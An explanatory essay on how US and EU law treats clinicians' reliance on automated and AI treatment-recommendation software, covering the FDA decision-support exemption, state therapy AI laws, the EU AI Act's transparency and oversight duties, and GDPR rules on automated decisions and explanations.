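*Psychological Assessment Versus Psychological Testing* (Matarazzo, 1990) observed that lawyers in child custody and personal injury cases were already asking psychologists "sophisticated questions" about the validity of their tests. Automated interpretation makes some of those questions hard to answer. For example, if a psychologist's report on a father in a custody dispute includes the computer's sentence about keeping problems to himself, his lawyer might ask where that sentence came from.

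If the rule is public, the psychologist can go through its conditions one by one. She may have to admit that the sentence in the report depended on a hysteria score of 70 and would have disappeared at 69. The lawyer can then ask how much that score varies from week to week, and the judge can decide how seriously to take the sentence. If the rule is a trade secret, she can say only that the program produced the sentence, and the father can't challenge the rule because nobody in the room has seen it.

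Her professional duties conflict here. She has to support her opinions with evidence and explain them. But under the draft code she would also have to keep test materials secure and avoid making their scoring and interpretation public, because people who know how a test works can fake their answers. The publisher also has a commercial reason for secrecy. A judge can sometimes get round the problem by letting both sides' experts see the rules on condition that they keep them confidential.

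The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which concerned COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether someone will commit another crime. Its developer wouldn't reveal how the tool weighted its inputs. The court allowed judges to consider the score at sentencing, but not as the deciding factor, and it required a written warning about the tool's limits, including the secrecy around its weighting. The warning gives judges a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a particular defendant's score is wrong.

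A psychologist has more freedom than a judge who receives a finished score, because she decides what goes into her report. She can interpret the scale scores herself, which have published norms and error rates, alongside her interviews and the records. She can treat the computer's sentence as a suggestion to check, for example by asking the father's sister whether he tends to keep problems to himself. If his sister and the records support it, the psychologist no longer needs the computer's sentence as evidence. If they don't, and she can't find out how the program produced it, she should leave it out.

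## What understanding does the law require?

A psychologist who can't find out how a program reached a conclusion can leave that conclusion out of her report. Lawmakers can go further by requiring the developer to disclose how the program works, the employer to train its staff, or the clinician to check every result. Most of their rules are about supplying information, because requiring a company to provide a manual is much easier than requiring a therapist to understand it.

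Suppose the manual for the invented model explains that employment determines the recommendation, but the therapist has never opened it. She won't realise that her patient's new job changes the advice, even though the company has made that information available.

### The American exemption

In the United States, software intended for diagnosing or treating a disease is normally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. Congress made an exception in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Decision-support software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

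1. It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency reads these criteria. The FDA still listed it as final in early September. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways. Psychologists count as health professionals.

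For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. They should also explain in plain language how they built the algorithm, whose data they used and how the algorithm performed in validation studies. For each patient, the software should show the facts relevant to the recommendation and point out missing or unexpected data. A therapist who read all this would know most of what a clinician can know about an algorithm, but might have only a rough idea of how it combines its inputs.

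One of the FDA's examples is a program that ranks treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies. The user knows its purpose and inputs, and has time to study the evidence. But the program doesn't provide the full study reports, show which studies best match the patient, or display the warnings on the treatments' labels, so the FDA considers it a device. A similar program for chemotherapy drugs provides all three and is exempt. In both examples, the outcome depends on what information is available to the user, whether or not doctors read it.

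Exempt software doesn't go through FDA review, so a therapist who hears that a program "isn't a medical device" has more reason to examine the evidence herself. Software that doesn't meet the exemption criteria can still reach the market with FDA authorisation, even if therapists can't review the basis for its recommendations. American law thus lets developers avoid device regulation by disclosing that basis, but it doesn't require this disclosure for all decision-support software.

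### A published formula and a chatbot

Publishing a regression's weights would not be enough for the exemption. Another of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but it fails the fourth criterion because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

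The developers of the algorithm that chooses between CBT and counselling could supply all three. An American psychologist would then learn that the training and test records came from a single English service, and might reasonably doubt that the algorithm suits her clinic. The invented model would probably fail because it has no validation results, although its two formulas are short.

Under the third criterion, the FDA expects software to offer options rather than a specific directive. A ranked list with CBT first and counselling second fits this description. Software that gives a single recommendation does not, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes this approach as more relaxed than the 2022 version.

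One program that benefits from this policy sorts people with chronic back pain into conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon, and a professional reviews the result. StratCare's choice between brief and intensive therapy looks similar. But if CBT and counselling would both be appropriate, a developer would be safer showing both with their predicted scores.

None of the FDA's examples mentions a language model, so its position has to be inferred from the general criteria. A company that sold a chatbot for choosing therapies would struggle to meet the fourth criterion. It could hardly describe an enormous body of training text in a way that let a therapist compare it with her own patients, and the chatbot's stated reasons might not be what produced its answer. A program would have a better chance if it used a language model only to find the relevant passage in a clinical guideline and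 displayed that passage beside the patient's details, because the therapist could check the match herself.

A general-purpose chatbot may not be a medical device, because the legal definition depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. A therapist who uses one to help choose between CBT and counselling may therefore be relying on software whose maker never had to meet any of these criteria.

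### Review and approval in Illinois

Some American states regulate the therapist directly. Illinois's 2025 *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients therapeutically, or generate "therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without review and approval by the licensed professional". When they use AI for permitted tasks, they must keep full responsibility for its output. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

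According to Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), a press release about the bill, licensed therapists cannot use AI to make treatment plans. The law firm HeplerBroom thinks they can, as long as they review and approve each plan before using it. HeplerBroom's reading fits the Act's wording better, because the phrase about review and approval would be pointless if the Act banned all such plans. But the Act also limits AI to administrative and "supplementary" support, and its examples of the latter, such as keeping records and finding referrals, don't include choosing a treatment. A cautious therapist in Illinois would want legal advice before using a treatment-recommendation algorithm.

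The Act doesn't define "review". A therapist who reads the intake form, compares it with the recommendation and considers what the model leaves out has reviewed the recommendation, but one who glances at the word "counselling" and clicks "approve" might claim to have reviewed it too. The Act doesn't require a therapist to know the model's inputs or error rate, though she would find it hard to defend her approval if she didn't know them.

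The Act also bars licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", with no exception for results that a professional reviews. A program that derives a mood score from a patient's voice seems to fall under this ban, however well the therapist understands it. Adding up the nine PHQ-9 answers probably wouldn't count as AI, but a model that estimates depression from the same answers is harder to classify.

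Nevada and Texas set different limits in 2025. Nevada's AB 406 bars mental health providers from using AI to deliver care directly to patients, but lets them use it for administrative work if they check its output. Texas's SB 1188 lets health practitioners use AI for recommendations about diagnosis and treatment if they review the records it creates and tell patients about it. Like Illinois, both states require a review but don't specify what the reviewer must know.

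### When is a psychological tool high-risk in Europe?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 reserves its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. A psychological tool can become high-risk in two ways.

One way an AI system can qualify as high-risk is by being a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. Software that provides information for treatment decisions generally belongs in class IIa or higher, which requires this assessment. This would cover most commercial software that recommends a therapy for depression, but not an application that only books appointments. A tool that a clinic builds for its own patients may not qualify this way, because separate rules apply to devices made in-house.

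The other way is through a list of sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III. As adopted in 2024, the list includes AI systems that evaluate job applicants, recognise emotions, or help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care. A personality assessment that uses AI to filter job applicants would therefore be high-risk even though it isn't used for treatment. The Danish online service's model would probably be high-risk too if it decided whom to accept. It is less clear whether the list covers a model that only suggests a programme for people the service has already accepted.

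A simple regression may fall outside the AI Act. The Act covers systems that infer how to generate their outputs, and guidelines the European Commission published in 2025 exclude some basic statistical methods. Developers could disagree about whether the Act covers a published formula, but even a formula it doesn't cover could still be a medical device.

### Enabling people to understand

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Each system must come with clear instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people.

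Article 14 requires developers to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limitations, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. This is close to a description of appropriate reliance. But "enable" only requires developers to make understanding possible. A developer could comply by providing good instructions and an override button, even if a particular therapist never learned when to override the system.

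Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer that assigned oversight to a therapist who didn't know what the model predicts would struggle to show that the therapist was competent. However, the Act doesn't specify how much competence is needed for each tool, or require an examination.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and other regulated products. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

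A developer that lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. (Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.) A therapist in 2029 could therefore be using a high-risk system whose developer never had to write the instructions that Article 13 requires.

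The amendment also allows the Commission to limit some duties for medical devices where the device rules already give equal protection. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. It may limit duties in Articles 13 and 14, among others, but not those in Article 26. Employers could therefore still have to choose competent overseers even if part of the developer's duty to inform those overseers is removed.

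Article 4 of the EU's AI Act already applies, and it covers all AI systems. It originally required developers and the organisations using their systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The amended version requires them to "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy, but not to guarantee any specific level for any individual. EU lawmakers thought the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened small ones.

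That is a reasonable concern for a therapist in private practice, who would otherwise have had to work out what "sufficient" meant for every program she used. But the old wording at least referred to what staff knew. A service can now comply by offering a suitable course, even if the course doesn't correct some therapists' misunderstandings.

### When the recommendation becomes the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people, including patients, the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A service would normally argue that this right doesn't apply because its software only recommends a treatment and the therapist decides.

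The German credit agency SCHUFA made a similar argument. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA calculated her credit score, and SCHUFA maintained that the decision was the bank's. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in 2023. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to start, carry out or end a contract with someone.

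If a therapist accepts all 200 recommendations she receives in a year, a patient could argue that the software made those decisions and that the therapist's approval was a formality. The argument is strongest if the software sent the patient to guided self-help and so kept the patient from high-intensity therapy. It is weaker if two therapies were equally available and their predicted results differed by one point, because the choice may not have affected the patient significantly.

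The acceptance rate can't show whether a therapist relies on the software, because she may agree with a recommendation without relying on it. If she writes down her own choice first and the recommendation then matches it, she hasn't relied on the software at all. This is much harder to show if she leaves the field blank until the recommendation appears.

A therapist's understanding of the software may also affect whether a decision counts as automated. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If a therapist is free to override the software but doesn't know enough about it to recognise when she should, she has the authority but lacks the competence. On this reading, that could help turn the software's recommendation into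 an automated decision.

Article 22 forbids automated decisions based on health data, such as PHQ-9 scores, unless the patient has explicitly consented or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest. Even then, the service must have suitable safeguards. A service that had relied on its therapists' approval might have had no lawful basis for hundreds of past decisions.

This extends the court's reasoning well beyond credit scoring, and it appears to be untested for therapists. A court could distinguish the cases because a therapist, unlike a typical bank refusing a loan, meets the patient, has professional duties towards her and can change the treatment after a few weeks.

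### An explanation the patient can use

If a recommendation does count as an automated decision, the patient has a right to an explanation. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, it gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and added only that it had given certain facts about her equal weight.

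An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought the woman needed the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her on each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year for comparison. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead required the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had "actually applied". A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet that requirement. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

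For the invented patient, a service could write:

> The program used your depression score, your employment status and your answers about personality. It predicted a slightly better result with counselling than with CBT, by 1 point on a 27-point scale. If you had a job, it would have recommended CBT by the same margin. Your depression score did not affect the choice.

A patient could use this to point out that she started work on Monday. Two formulas with six weights would describe the model completely, but many patients couldn't use them to find the error. The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that patients can understand but that doesn't accurately describe how the recommendation was made. The ruling doesn't require the service to say how often the program is wrong, so an explanation could be lawful even if the recommendation is worthless.

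Companies can't refuse to give an explanation just because their method is a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. The EU Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when trade secrets were at stake.

The patient's right to an explanation of the software's logic depends on how much the therapist deferred to the software. If the therapist really made the decision herself, Article 22 and this right don't apply, but the patient can still see their own data and have errors corrected.

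Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of the gap, because it also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. If a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the right covers only systems that are high-risk because they appear in Annex III. A job applicant could use it to question an AI personality assessment, but a patient generally couldn't use it if their therapist used a medical device to choose between CBT and counselling.

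### How could anyone check?

Inspectors can check documents far more easily than they can check what a therapist knows. The table lists what each rule requires and the evidence that would come closest to showing whether it is met.

| Rule | Does it demand understanding? | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | No, the developer makes the basis available for review | Labelling, screens and usability tests |
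| Illinois Act | Not explicitly, but the therapist must review and approve | Her reasons, and the time she spent on each plan |
| AI Act, Article 4 | No, the organisation supports learning | Course content and attendance |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | No, the developer makes understanding possible | Instructions, and a trial of the override function |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, the overseer must be competent | Results on invented cases with planted errors |
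| GDPR, Article 22 | Indirectly, because human involvement must be real | Choices recorded before the recommendation appeared |
| GDPR, Article 15 (right to an explanation) | The explanation must be intelligible to the patient | Whether patients can say what would have changed the result |

Some of this evidence is easy to fake. If a regulator checked how long therapists spent on each plan, therapists could leave the plan open on screen without reading it. They could also write "reviewed and clinically appropriate" for every patient, whereas a specific reason is harder to write without having thought about the case.

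The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. A developer could give psychologists a patient whom the training data don't represent and see whether they notice. This would be a better test than asking whether they can find the page about the training data. No rule in the table prescribes it, but a regulator would learn much more from it than from the manual about whether clinicians could really review a recommendation.
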